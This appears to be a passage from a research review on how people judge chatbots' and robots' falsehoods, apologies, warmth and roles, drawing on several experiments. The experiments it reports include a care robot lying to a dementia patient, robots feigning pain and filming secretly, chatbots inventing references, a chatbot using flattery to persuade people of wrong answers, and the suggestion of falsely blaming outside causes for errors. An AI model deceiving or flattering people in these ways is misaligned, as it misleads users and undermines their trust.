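Participants' reasons suggest that the robot's purpose mattered. Of those who read about Maria, 58% justified the lie by saying that it spared her feelings or prevented harm, and only ten people said that nothing could justify it. For the feigned pain, 27% offered a common justification, nearly always that the robot was trying to bond with its colleague. For the filming, 24% offered one, usually that the robot was guarding against burglars, while 58 people called the filming unjustifiable.

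Approval of the lie varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many participants disapproved. Only about 64% explicitly named the lie when the researchers asked which behaviour they had been judging, and some of the others may have been judging the robot's care for Maria in general.

The stories differ in more than their purpose. Maria can't remember her husband's death, and her story rules out the obvious alternatives, because she will probably ask again if the robot ignores her and it can't consult her doctor every time. By contrast, a chatbot comforting a nervous passenger has true things it could say, for example that serious injuries are rare and that a seat belt prevents most of them. Participants were also onlookers, and the person who hears the comforting lie may judge it differently on finding out.

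Chatbots that offer comfort often say something like "I know how hard this is for you". In Danaher's classification, this resembles the robot's feigned pain because it suggests a feeling the chatbot may not have. But its purpose is closer to that of the lie to Maria. The experiment can't show whether people would approve of the kindness or object to the pretence.

The secret filming also changed whom participants suspected. Only 20% of those who read about it thought the robot alone was being deceptive, and 111 of the 161 named the owner or manager of the property. In each of the other two stories, more than three quarters blamed nobody else for deception. People seem more likely to suspect others besides the machine when its deception serves someone else.

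There seems to be no experiment in which people judge the same false sentence once as an answer and once as part of a game or story. The nearest evidence comes from Banks's interviews, in which some people were amused by the chatbot's flying dog, although the user in that conversation had asked for real travel advice.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who argues that users take part in a kind of make-believe and treat a chatbot's output as if it were someone's testimony. Users can still object to being given the wrong gate, because make-believe can have rules about truth. For example, a driver may play along with the idea that a navigation system is a helpful passenger and still object if it sends the car the wrong way.

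### A slip, an invention and a bias

People may react differently to different kinds of falsehood in a factual conversation. In the main experiment in *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people recruited online followed conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. The chatbot made a different error in each conversation.

In one conversation, the chatbot gives Alice the wrong time for a reservation because it has overlooked a time difference. In another, it recommends a nonexistent study of mindfulness. In the third, Alice says that she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

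The first two errors are false statements. The third is a suggestion, and any falsehood in it lies in what the chatbot assumes about women. The chatbot got the wrong time by misreading a real booking, but nothing supports the invented reference, so anyone who applies the justified-belief norm has more reason to object to the reference.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that such a mistake would make them angry and that they would not use the chatbot again. The researchers averaged these two ratings and sorted participants' written reactions into categories, some of which appear in the table.

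| | Wrong time | Invented reference | Biased suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and avoidance (1 to 7) | 3.43 | 3.69 | 3.27 |
| Called the error serious | 9% | 8% | 19% |
| Said trust would depend on later performance | 12% | 20% | 2% |
| Blamed the user's input or behaviour | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| Preferred apology | Explanatory | No clear preference | Empathic |

The differences in anger and avoidance were not statistically significant, and all three averages were below the midpoint of the scale. But participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after either the invented reference or the biased suggestion.

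An overlooked time difference has a specific cause that a user can watch out for, whereas an invented reference gives a reason to doubt every other reference. This may be why people can lose trust without getting angry. One participant wouldn't be angry about the invented reference "because it's one mistake", but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again because it might make another.

Participants were divided over the biased suggestion, with 19% calling it serious and 40% calling it minor. One thought Alice was "overly sensitive", while another saw "blatant sexism". Average anger was low partly because some participants didn't think the chatbot had done much wrong.

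The experiment used only one story for each kind of error, so some of these differences may come from the stories rather than the kind of error. For example, someone who never looks up academic papers may not care about an invented one, while nearly everyone can relate to needing to be somewhere on time. Participants also only predicted how much they would trust a chatbot, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone stopped using one.

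### Which apologies people prefer

In each conversation, Alice pointed out the problem, and the chatbot apologised and corrected itself. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the one they preferred. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", followed by the correction. An explanatory apology also gave the cause of the error, such as overlooking the time difference. An empathic apology focused on how the error might have affected Alice, such as by wasting her time.

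Overall, participants preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and empathic ones to rote ones (a plain "I'm sorry"). They had the same preferences when the chatbot gave the wrong time. When it made a biased suggestion, they preferred the empathic apology to both of the others, and did not prefer the explanatory apology to the rote one. When it invented a reference, no preference was statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

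About half of the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Among those who rejected one, 12% thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem in the conversation about careers, where the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data and some participants took this as a defence of the sexism. Explaining a prejudice can sound like excusing it, which is less of a risk when a chatbot explains how it miscalculated a time difference.

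Participants who thought chatbots less capable of thinking, planning or understanding feelings were more likely to choose empathic apologies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that apologies work because people see a mind in the chatbot. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that a warm tone makes up for the missing human qualities. The effect was modest (p = 0.024), and participants who enjoyed casual chat with chatbots also preferred empathic apologies, so there may be more than one explanation.

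These results show which apologies people like, but not whether apologising is better than silently correcting the error, because every version contained an apology. The correction also always worked, and Alice always thanked the chatbot for it.

### Whether an apology restores trust

Two experiments in a 2026 paper in the journal *AI and Society* included a group that received no apology. According to OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, participants took advice from either an AI system or a human expert. Some participants estimated weights, which have a correct answer, while others scored attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. The adviser gave several accurate estimates before making an obvious error, then either apologised in one of several ways or said nothing.

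The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has moved halfway, a score of 0.5. After the error and the apology, reliance on the AI system fell by 0.45 on average, and reliance on the human expert fell by 0.34. With a fall of 0.45, the person in this example would settle on 61 kg instead of 70 kg, almost ignoring the advice.

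Participants' stated confidence in the advice didn't show the same difference between AI and human advisers. A researcher who had measured only stated confidence would have concluded that participants forgave both about equally.

A simple apology from the AI system did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. An apology that also gave a cause for the error helped restore reliance in the weight task but not in the attractiveness task. An external cause, for example that the information fed into the system had not included similar images, helped more than an internal one, such as the system's inability to handle certain features of an image.

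A person who has made an incompetent mistake, by contrast, generally does best to accept the blame. The proposed explanation for the difference is that people think an AI system's abilities are fixed, so an admission of weakness leads them to expect the same error again, while a problem with the data might not recur. In the airport example, a chatbot might do better to say that the airline hadn't sent it the new gate than to say that it is bad at reading gate lists.

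This advice may not suit chatbots, which talk much more like people than a program that estimates weights does. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 participants played an investment game with an AI adviser that was either human-like or machine-like. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, the human-like adviser regained more trust when it blamed itself, and the machine-like one when it blamed its circumstances.

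*Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 participants, also found that people thought agents that apologised sincerely and took the blame were more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. But liking an agent is different from following its advice, and blaming another person is ruder than blaming missing data.

The kind of error may explain some of the disagreement. Blaming an external cause for a miscalculation may give people some reassurance that it won't happen again. The same explanation may sound evasive when the error looks like a moral failing, such as the career advice, because people want someone to take responsibility. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested both kinds of error with the same measure of trust.

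Konopka and Wiesche tested how 261 participants reacted to a conversational agent's response after a simulated failure. Some agents responded in a human way, with apologies and follow-up questions. Others explained how they had reached the result or showed what would have changed it. Both approaches restored stated trust to a similar degree, but more people went on using the agents that gave explanations.

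Apologies also seem to become less effective after repeated mistakes. World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes a study that compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and found that none of them fully restored people's trust after a robot had made three mistakes. The best kind of apology may depend on how serious the failure is. In *Polite or playful* (2026), which concerned service robots, apologies that matched the type of robot worked best after minor failures, but polite apologies worked best for every type after severe ones.

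An apology that persuades people to stop checking an unreliable chatbot produces over-reliance, though researchers in this field often treat restored trust as a success. A false explanation can also restore trust. The summary of the *AI and Society* paper suggests that blaming an outside cause for an internal fault might sometimes be permissible, for example to keep users of a navigation aid calm in a dangerous situation. A user who learned the truth would discover that they had been misled by the original error and then deliberately misled about its cause.

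A chatbot can give a false explanation without any such plan. A language model can write a convincing account of its error the same way it produced the error. Ashktorab and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the apologies themselves, so their participants didn't have to judge whether the explanation was true.

### Whether a chatbot's apology is empty

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can't really apologise, and that "chatbot apologies are bullshit". In a serious apology, the speaker expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust. A chatbot produces the words of an apology because people apologise in the texts it learned from. Magnus and colleagues doubt that it is the kind of speaker that could perform an apology, or the kind of moral agent whose apology would matter.

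The argument relies on a demanding idea of apology. The philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal in which the person apologising is actually responsible for the wrong, accepts the moral principle they broke, feels sorrow or guilt, means what they say, and commits to doing better. The recorded voice that apologises for keeping callers on hold is at the other extreme. It reaches the right person and mentions the delay, but callers would lose little if the company played music instead. A chatbot's apology can sound much closer to Smith's ideal, yet it lacks most of what the recording lacks.

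*Who's Sorry Now*, which Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also worked on, avoids the difficulty by studying users' reactions. For that purpose, it is enough that the chatbot's words would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely, and participants didn't need to believe that anyone was sorry. When asked about the human qualities of chatbots, about two thirds stressed that chatbots lack such things as emotions, consciousness or autonomy. Participants still preferred some apologies to others.

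*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review focusing on studies from 2020 to 2023, helps to show how much of an apology is left if Magnus and colleagues are right. It distinguishes three functions of an apology: comforting the injured person, showing that the offender accepts the rules they broke, and passing on information about what went wrong.

A chatbot that isn't a moral agent can't perform the second function, but it can perform the third if its explanation is true. A traveller who learns that the chatbot has no live gate data knows to check the departure board next time, whether or not the chatbot regrets anything. Comfort is less straightforward because kind words can make people feel better, but "I feel terrible about this" is also a claim about an inner state. The robot made the same kind of claim when it complained about being sore, and most participants disapproved.

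Harland and colleagues also list twelve components of a human apology. Nine can be put into words, among them regret, an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise to reform. One of the other three, which they call demonstration, is keeping the promises afterwards. A chatbot can easily write "It won't happen again", but one conversation doesn't normally change its underlying model, so it may well give the next traveller gate 42 again. The developer may correct the fault later, and some chatbots store notes about a user.

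Some users seem to believe that AI can learn or improve. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 14% of the reactions to the invented reference and 10% of those to the wrong time expressed this belief. One participant thought the mistake "should be enough for the AI to learn" not to repeat it. A promise to do better could mislead such a person even if the rest of the apology were true.

People care who an apology comes from. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* reports that when a company apologised in a crisis, apologies written by AI provoked more negative emotion than those written by people, although a warm tone reduced the effect. In that situation, readers could expect a person at the company to take responsibility. A traveller may expect the same of an airline whose chatbot apologises for giving the wrong gate. The chatbot's "I'm sorry" can make it less obvious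 that the airline itself hasn't said anything.

The early evidence in the review is mixed on whether apologies from machines help. In one earlier study, an apology made an agent likeable again but did little to restore people's opinion of its intelligence. That reaction is sensible if the apology contains no evidence that the agent has improved.

### Conversations that go on

Most of these experiments cover one error, one objection and one reply. Ashktorab and colleagues chose errors that fit into a single answer, that a user could plausibly detect, and that the chatbot then corrected. Zhan and colleagues' interviews with ChatGPT users showed that real conversations are often more complicated.

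*Who's Sorry Now* included a chatbot that insisted on its mistake whatever the user said, but the researchers used it only to check that participants were paying attention, so the study doesn't show how people judge such a chatbot. Participants in the *AI and Society* experiments received repeated advice, but it consisted of numerical estimates, which leave little to argue about.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are closer to real use, because participants could question the chatbot for up to five minutes about each problem. Talking to it didn't help them find out that it was unreliable. When nobody told them the correct answers, a chatbot that had always argued for wrong answers changed their minds 48% of the time, and one that had always argued for right answers did so 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive.

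The conversation itself made the advice more persuasive. In the third experiment, chatting with the model changed participants' answers substantially more than a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A user who objects to a false answer and is praised for asking a perceptive question may therefore be more likely to accept the answer than a user who never objected.

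However, the model in these experiments had instructions to keep arguing for its answer. Researchers have not yet run a comparable experiment in which a chatbot makes a false statement in a live conversation, either apologises or insists when the user objects, and then gives another answer, to see what the user does with it. An apology could remind people to check the next answer, or it could make the chatbot seem so conscientious that they don't bother.

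## How the chatbot's assigned role and personality change the judgement

An airline could call its chatbot "Flight Information" and have it give the wrong gate in one plain sentence. Or it could call it Sam, describe it as a travel companion, and have it write, "Great question! I'd head for gate 42." Both chatbots give the same wrong gate, but they differ in role, manner and human-like detail. A traveller who is more forgiving of Sam could be responding to any of these differences.

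The role is the job the chatbot appears to do, such as doctor, tutor or companion. It probably most affects the standard people apply. Someone who asks a doctor about a dose expects the doctor to know the answer, while a companion who mentions one may only be chatting. A "doctor" label could therefore raise the standard but also discourage checking, since people usually see a doctor to avoid having to work out the answer themselves.

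Manner is how the chatbot talks, for example warmly or neutrally. Warmth can make an error seem well meant, so people blame the chatbot less, and it can make checking seem unnecessary. In an experiment on online shopping with 320 participants, *Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective* found that a warm style lowered the risk customers perceived, while a competent style did not. But *Mind the Style* (2026) cites evidence that people may find a friendly style unsuitable when they just want to get a task done.

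Human-like details include a name, a face and the word "I". Joo's participants tended to blame an AI system more if they saw a human-like mind in it. However, *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human. Both findings can hold because people forgive only those they hold responsible. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (2025) likewise links people's emotional reactions to an error with whether the agent that made it is human and with the agent's "perceived experience", which in this field usually means its apparent capacity to feel.

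### What people expect of an AI in a human role

Calling a chatbot a "tutor" can raise the standard people hold it to only if they expect from an AI tutor what they expect from a human one. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, asked 432 US adults about seven relationships: coworkers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, romantic partners, and close friends. Some participants read about two humans and others about a human and a superintelligent AI, in a world ten years from now.

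Participants rated how far each party should or should not follow four kinds of norm. Care means helping others because they need it, without expecting anything back. Hierarchy concerns who has authority over whom, transaction concerns fair exchange, and mating concerns romance and sex.

Participants strongly endorsed care between human friends and partners but often resisted it when one of them was an AI. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. For example, they thought a human student should have the same authority as an AI teacher.

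Expectations about exchange in romantic relationships were similar whether the partner was a human or an AI (the distributions of answers differed by 0.15 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). But expectations did not carry over completely from humans to AIs for any relationship or any of the four kinds of norm.

The survey had no questions about false statements, so the following is inference. Students often accept what a teacher says because of the teacher's authority. If people don't grant an AI tutor that authority, they may think a student should have questioned a false date it gave in a history lesson. They might then blame the student more for repeating the error than if it had come from a human teacher.

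Friends sometimes excuse each other's white lies as a form of care. People who don't think care belongs in a relationship with an AI companion have less reason to excuse its lies this way, and could see its false reassurance as manipulation. Yet participants in the study by Rosero and colleagues approved, on average, of the robot that lied to Maria about her dead husband. They may have judged the lie by what it did for her, regardless of her relationship with the robot.

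Patients expect both care and authority from a human therapist, so a therapist's false claim about medication violates both expectations. People might feel less betrayed by an AI therapist because they expected less of it, even though the claim could do just as much harm. A shop's chatbot that misstates a price breaks the terms of an exchange, and customers would probably hold the shop to the quoted price. Users direct an AI assistant's work, so people may think users should also check it.

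People may expect little care from an AI and still expect it to be accurate. In the airport-gate study, participants accepted less from the chatbot than from the employee. The survey was also about a superintelligent AI, and people may have reasons for not wanting to give it more authority that don't apply to an airline's chatbot. The paper doesn't specify whether participants objected to an AI caring for a human or to a human having to care for an AI. Only an objection to the AI caring for a human would affect how they judge its kind lies. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) adds that expectations about roles differ between societies, and probably will for AI too.

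### The same wrong advice from four speakers

No experiment seems to have shown people the same false answer and varied only whether the chatbot was labelled as a doctor, a tutor or a companion. In the closest study, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain showed WhatsApp-style conversations to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who had an average of 15 years' experience and had never used a chatbot based on a language model.

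The chatbots had four identities. One was a neutral information bot with a picture of a robot. Another reported what most local health workers did. A third talked like a friend and told stories about a named colleague. The last displayed the health department's emblem and cited official guidelines.

Each worker saw four answers and said whether she would follow each one. About half the answers were wrong. Some questions, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, had a clear answer in the official rules. Others, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth, had answers that were harder to apply in practice.

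| Chatbot's identity | Followed wrong advice, clear question | Followed wrong advice, difficult question | Followed correct advice, clear question | Followed correct advice, difficult question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 56% | 53% | 82% | 86% |
| Other health workers | 57% | 80% | 87% | 71% |
| Friendly colleague | 90% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Health department | 9% | 7% | 90% | 89% |

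The workers followed the friendly colleague chatbot's wrong advice slightly more often than its correct advice. With the health department's chatbot, they accepted most of the correct advice and rejected nearly all of the wrong advice. But when they compared the chatbots in pairs, they preferred the friendly colleague in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health department's chatbot in only 11.

In interviews, workers said that an official label encouraged them to check. One said that she already knew the right answer, but "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". Another said that the friendly version had got "a quick yes" from her.

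Another possible explanation is that the four answers didn't make the same claim. On hospital births, the health department's wrong answer was that the guidelines tell workers not to insist if the family refuses. Workers trained on those guidelines could recognise this as false. The friendly chatbot's wrong answer was that a colleague had stopped counselling a family that resisted. That could easily be true, and it is bad advice only if the worker takes it as an example to follow. It is closer to misleading than to false, and training helps workers less in rejecting it.

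The identities also differed in tone and wording as well as role, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The percentages imply that each figure for wrong advice is based on only 11 to 20 answers, and that the 9% is one answer out of 11. The paper reports identical regression coefficients for clear and difficult questions, so it's unclear whether the researchers tested the two separately.

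Wadhwa and colleagues took the questions from the workers' own training material. A patient without that training has nothing to compare the answer with, even after slowing down to think about it. The experiment therefore can't rule out that an official label might make patients more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Chatbots compared with human professionals

Researchers can also present the same text as coming from either a chatbot or a human professional. In two preregistered experiments in Germany, published in 2026, participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation about the health risks.

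In the first experiment, with 508 participants, the adviser was a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Half the participants also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance.

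Many participants may have overlooked the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about it, but excluding them didn't substantially change the results. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were much more strongly related to their ratings than the disclaimer was.

The chatbot in the sunscreen study also gave only correct information, and the warning that Nahar and colleagues tested didn't significantly change ratings of true answers either. The sunscreen result is therefore weak evidence about whether the disclaimer would have helped people reject wrong advice.

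The second experiment had 1,059 participants and compared ChatAI with a human scientist who gave the same information. Participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They also rated the information as more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they thought people would see a machine as more objective. But participants saw the scientist as more objective, and this statistically accounted for most of the scientist's advantage in trustworthiness.

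The experiment changed both the role and whether the speaker was human, so it doesn't show that calling a chatbot a scientist would make people trust it more. The label might make people trust it less if they see it as a pretence. Most of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed objected to the chatbot that claimed to be a licensed counsellor.

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) comes closer to separating the two, because both speakers had the role of tutor. Computer science students received feedback from a tutor they believed to be either a human or an AI. Their belief made little difference to how helpful or reliable they found the feedback, and they praised and criticised both tutors. The researchers could not rule out a difference in how students reacted to the tutors' mistakes. People may judge the two equally when the teaching goes well but explain their errors differently,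 for example by assuming that the human was tired and the AI doesn't understand the subject.

### Warmth and checking

*The Decision to Verify* kept the chatbot's role the same and varied its manner. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 had already answered each question, and three of its answers were wrong. For the mirror question, it chose Asian elephants, but the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins.

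Some participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, whose answers had the same content but began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked or on how many questions they got right. But when the chatbot was wrong, participants were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm (b = 0.72, p = 0.030). This roughly doubles the odds of agreeing, so someone who would accept a neutral chatbot's wrong answer half the time would accept a warm one's about two times in three.

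Agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers could rise without an equal fall in accuracy because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

The researchers conclude that warmth sways people mainly when the chatbot is wrong and other sources contradict it. But warmth may just make people a little more agreeable in general, which does harm only when the answer is false. The figures fit this simpler explanation at least as well. When the chatbot was right, warmth increased agreement by almost as much (b = 0.66), though the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The effect across all answers was not significant either (p = 0.077), so the evidence for both explanations is weak.

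The experiment may also underestimate the effect of warmth. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.66, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. Many people also dropped out rather than install the browser extension, and those who stayed may not be typical users.

Few participants seemed aware of any influence from the chatbot's warmth. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against. One of the four complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

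Participants' own opinion of what chatbots can do was much more strongly related to their choices. If they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they were far less likely to accept its answer, so they rejected more false answers but also more true ones.

### When a warm manner fits the situation

People may also judge a chatbot's warmth favourably or unfavourably depending on the topic. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Each participant first spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot about personal stress. The chatbot was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or competent, with a formal and efficient style.

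The participants then read a moral dilemma that involved either life and death or less serious harm. The chatbot either recommended harming one person to help more people or refused to cause harm. They then rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, its moral agency (whether it seemed able to make deliberate choices and be responsible for them) and its moral emotion (whether it seemed to feel or show concern).

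Style alone had little effect on how much moral agency or emotion participants attributed to the chatbot. In the less serious dilemmas, they tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. In the life-and-death dilemmas, they attributed more agency and emotion to the competent one, particularly when it accepted harm to one person to save others. Zhang suggests that people want careful reasoning and accountability when a chatbot recommends such a trade-off.

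The experiment tested moral recommendations, which aren't false in the way a wrong gate number is, and it included no factual errors. If the pattern does extend to factual errors, a cheerful tone might make people more forgiving of a chatbot that gets a café's opening hours wrong, and less forgiving of one that gets an emergency exit wrong. The competent chatbot was also more formal and more focused on the task than the warm one. Warmth and competence are separate traits, and the experiment varied both at once, so it can't show which of them people were responding to.

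### Names, small talk and typing

Human-like details can be as small as the dots that show someone is typing. In the second sunscreen experiment, all participants saw the same information, but some saw it unfold gradually as a conversation with typing indicators, while others saw it all at once under headings. Participants who saw the gradual version found both the chatbot and the scientist more objective and more trustworthy. The researchers had expected that version to make the chatbot seem less like an impartial machine.

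Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, gave their chatbot much more human-like detail. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot with a face. Drew asked how their day was going and told them that its favourite cuisine was Italian. It then made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed.

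After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from another chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage. All three reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount, but they affected Drew's reputation differently.

| Who corrected Drew's claim | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
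| A webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Some participants saw Drew's correction as a sign of honesty, and one said, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew". Participants who felt closer to Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. That closeness might also have made the false claim more convincing initially, but the experiment didn't test this.

Sen and Lee conclude that Drew protected its credibility by correcting itself. But participants rated Drew only at the end, so the ratings can't show how much the error had damaged its credibility. All participants also talked to the same friendly Drew, so a chatbot with no name or small talk might have recovered just as well. The researchers scripted Drew's correction, whereas an ordinary chatbot may never detect its error.

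Participants who received the correction from Dr. Kerry rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59, well above Drew's. The title may have raised the rating, but Dr. Kerry had also just given the right answer and shown that Drew's was wrong.

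## Whether more capable systems are judged more harshly when wrong

Suppose the traveller could have asked either of two chatbots for the gate. One is new, and its maker advertises it as the most advanced available. The other is an old one that the airline has not replaced. Both wrongly answer "Gate 42". It seems natural for the traveller to judge the advanced chatbot more harshly, because its maker promised more.

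The traveller could judge the advanced chatbot more harshly in several ways. Their confidence in it could fall further than it would in the old one, they could end up thinking less of it than of the old one, or they could blame it more, whatever they now think of its accuracy. One wrong answer can produce any of these reactions without the others, and most experiments measure only one of them.

### How far one error should lower confidence

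After an error, people's opinion of a more trusted chatbot can fall further than their opinion of a less trusted one and still end up higher. Suppose a person believes that a chatbot gives correct answers with probability *m*, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from watching *n* answers. Someone who puts the accuracy at 95% with *n* = 20 is treated as having seen 19 correct answers out of 20. If the next answer is wrong, the record becomes 19 out of 21, or 90.5%. In general, one error lowers the belief from *m* to *mn*/(*n* + 1), a fall of *m*/(*n* + 1).

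| Believed accuracy | Firmness of the belief (*n*) | Belief after one error | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 60% | 20 | 57.1% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 4 | 76.0% | 19.0 |
| 60% | 4 | 48.0% | 12.0 |

When people are equally sure how reliable two systems are, the same error lowers their confidence in the better system more, though they still trust it more than the other. The larger fall is not evidence that people treat capable systems unfairly, because a perfect reasoner's confidence would also fall more.

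The firmness of the belief matters more than its level. One error lowers belief in the 95% system by 4.5 points if the user has long experience with it, but by 19 points if the belief rests on very little evidence. The better system ends up below the worse one only if people's good opinion of it has almost no evidence behind it. A 95% belief with the weight of a single observation falls to 47.5%, below the 57.1% left to the mediocre system in the table. Someone might hold a belief that weak about a chatbot they know only from advertising, but probably not about one they have used every day for a year.

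The arithmetic leaves out blame. The traveller may still think the advanced chatbot is right nine times out of ten, but blame it more for this error because it could have looked up the live gate data. The formula also gives every error the same weight, whereas people may learn more from some errors than from others.

### Disappointment, reputation and blame

Researchers use the term "expectation violation" for a gap between how people expected a system to perform and how it performed. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two psychological theories that make opposite predictions about such gaps.

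According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. If an advanced chatbot gave a traveller the wrong gate for a flight, the error would then disappoint more than the same error from an older chatbot. According to assimilation theory, people adjust their perceptions to fit their expectations, so they would excuse a lapse by a chatbot with a good reputation. The traveller might suppose that the airline moved the flight to another gate just after the chatbot answered.

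People may also blame an agent more when it could have known better. Passengers may forgive a trainee who names the wrong gate but not a supervisor who had the same information on the screen. This could be true whichever theory is right, because a traveller can excuse a chatbot's overall record and still blame it for one answer.

### Labels that promise competence

Khadpe and colleagues tested the two theories by changing only the description of a chatbot. Participants planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris with what they believed was an AI system, but trained customer-support workers wrote the replies, without knowing which description the participant had read. The description said the bot was modelled on a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, an inexperienced teenager or a toddler. A control group read no such description.

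In the first study, which kept 140 participants, the labels suggesting low competence did better once people had used the system.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Low-competence label | High-competence label |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

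A second study used five labels with rising levels of competence. The system scored 4.42 for intention to go on using it when it was labelled a toddler, and 3.35 when it was labelled a trained professional. But in a third study, where 80 people saw only a description of the system, they said they were less likely to try it if the label suggested low competence. Low-competence labels scored 1.5 and high-competence ones 2.95.

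Khadpe and colleagues take this as support for contrast theory, and conclude that people forgive mistakes less readily in a system they expected to be competent. The experiment gives little direct evidence for the conclusion about mistakes, because the workers performed at a human level throughout and came closest to failing when they admitted lacking some piece of information. Even the system with the high-competence label did better than its users had expected, with usability rising from 3.10 to 3.58, so the study compares systems that exceeded expectations by different amounts. Khadpe and colleagues recommend that later experiments lower the system's real competence and let it fail at the task.

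Stating a system's accuracy as a percentage affects people differently from giving it a label. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a statistical model's prediction and could change their own. Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, and halfway through, all participants learned that it had been right 80% of the time so far.

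This design disappoints some people and pleasantly surprises others. After the halfway point, people who had read a higher figure still trusted the model more, measured both by ratings and by how often they switched to its prediction. If disappointment had outweighed the stated figure, people who had read "95%" would have trusted the model less than people who had read "60%". The effect of the stated figure was smaller than before the feedback, as one would expect if people were combining it with what they had seen.

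In a second experiment, a model's stated accuracy had almost no effect on people's trust after they had seen it be right only 55% of the time. An exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, also suggested that people gained trust in a model that outperformed them, except when it fell far short of its stated accuracy. A large enough gap between stated and actual accuracy may therefore damage trust in itself.

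The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues repeated the stated accuracy with every prediction and never revealed which predictions were wrong, so participants had good reason to keep using that figure. The travel planners could see how well each reply met their needs, and they learned nothing useful from the word "toddler" about a booking system that plainly worked. They also rated how much they wanted to use the service again, which depends on satisfaction as well as accuracy.

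*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's trust more than the confidence it attached to each prediction. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to make accuracy figures easier to understand, but this did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

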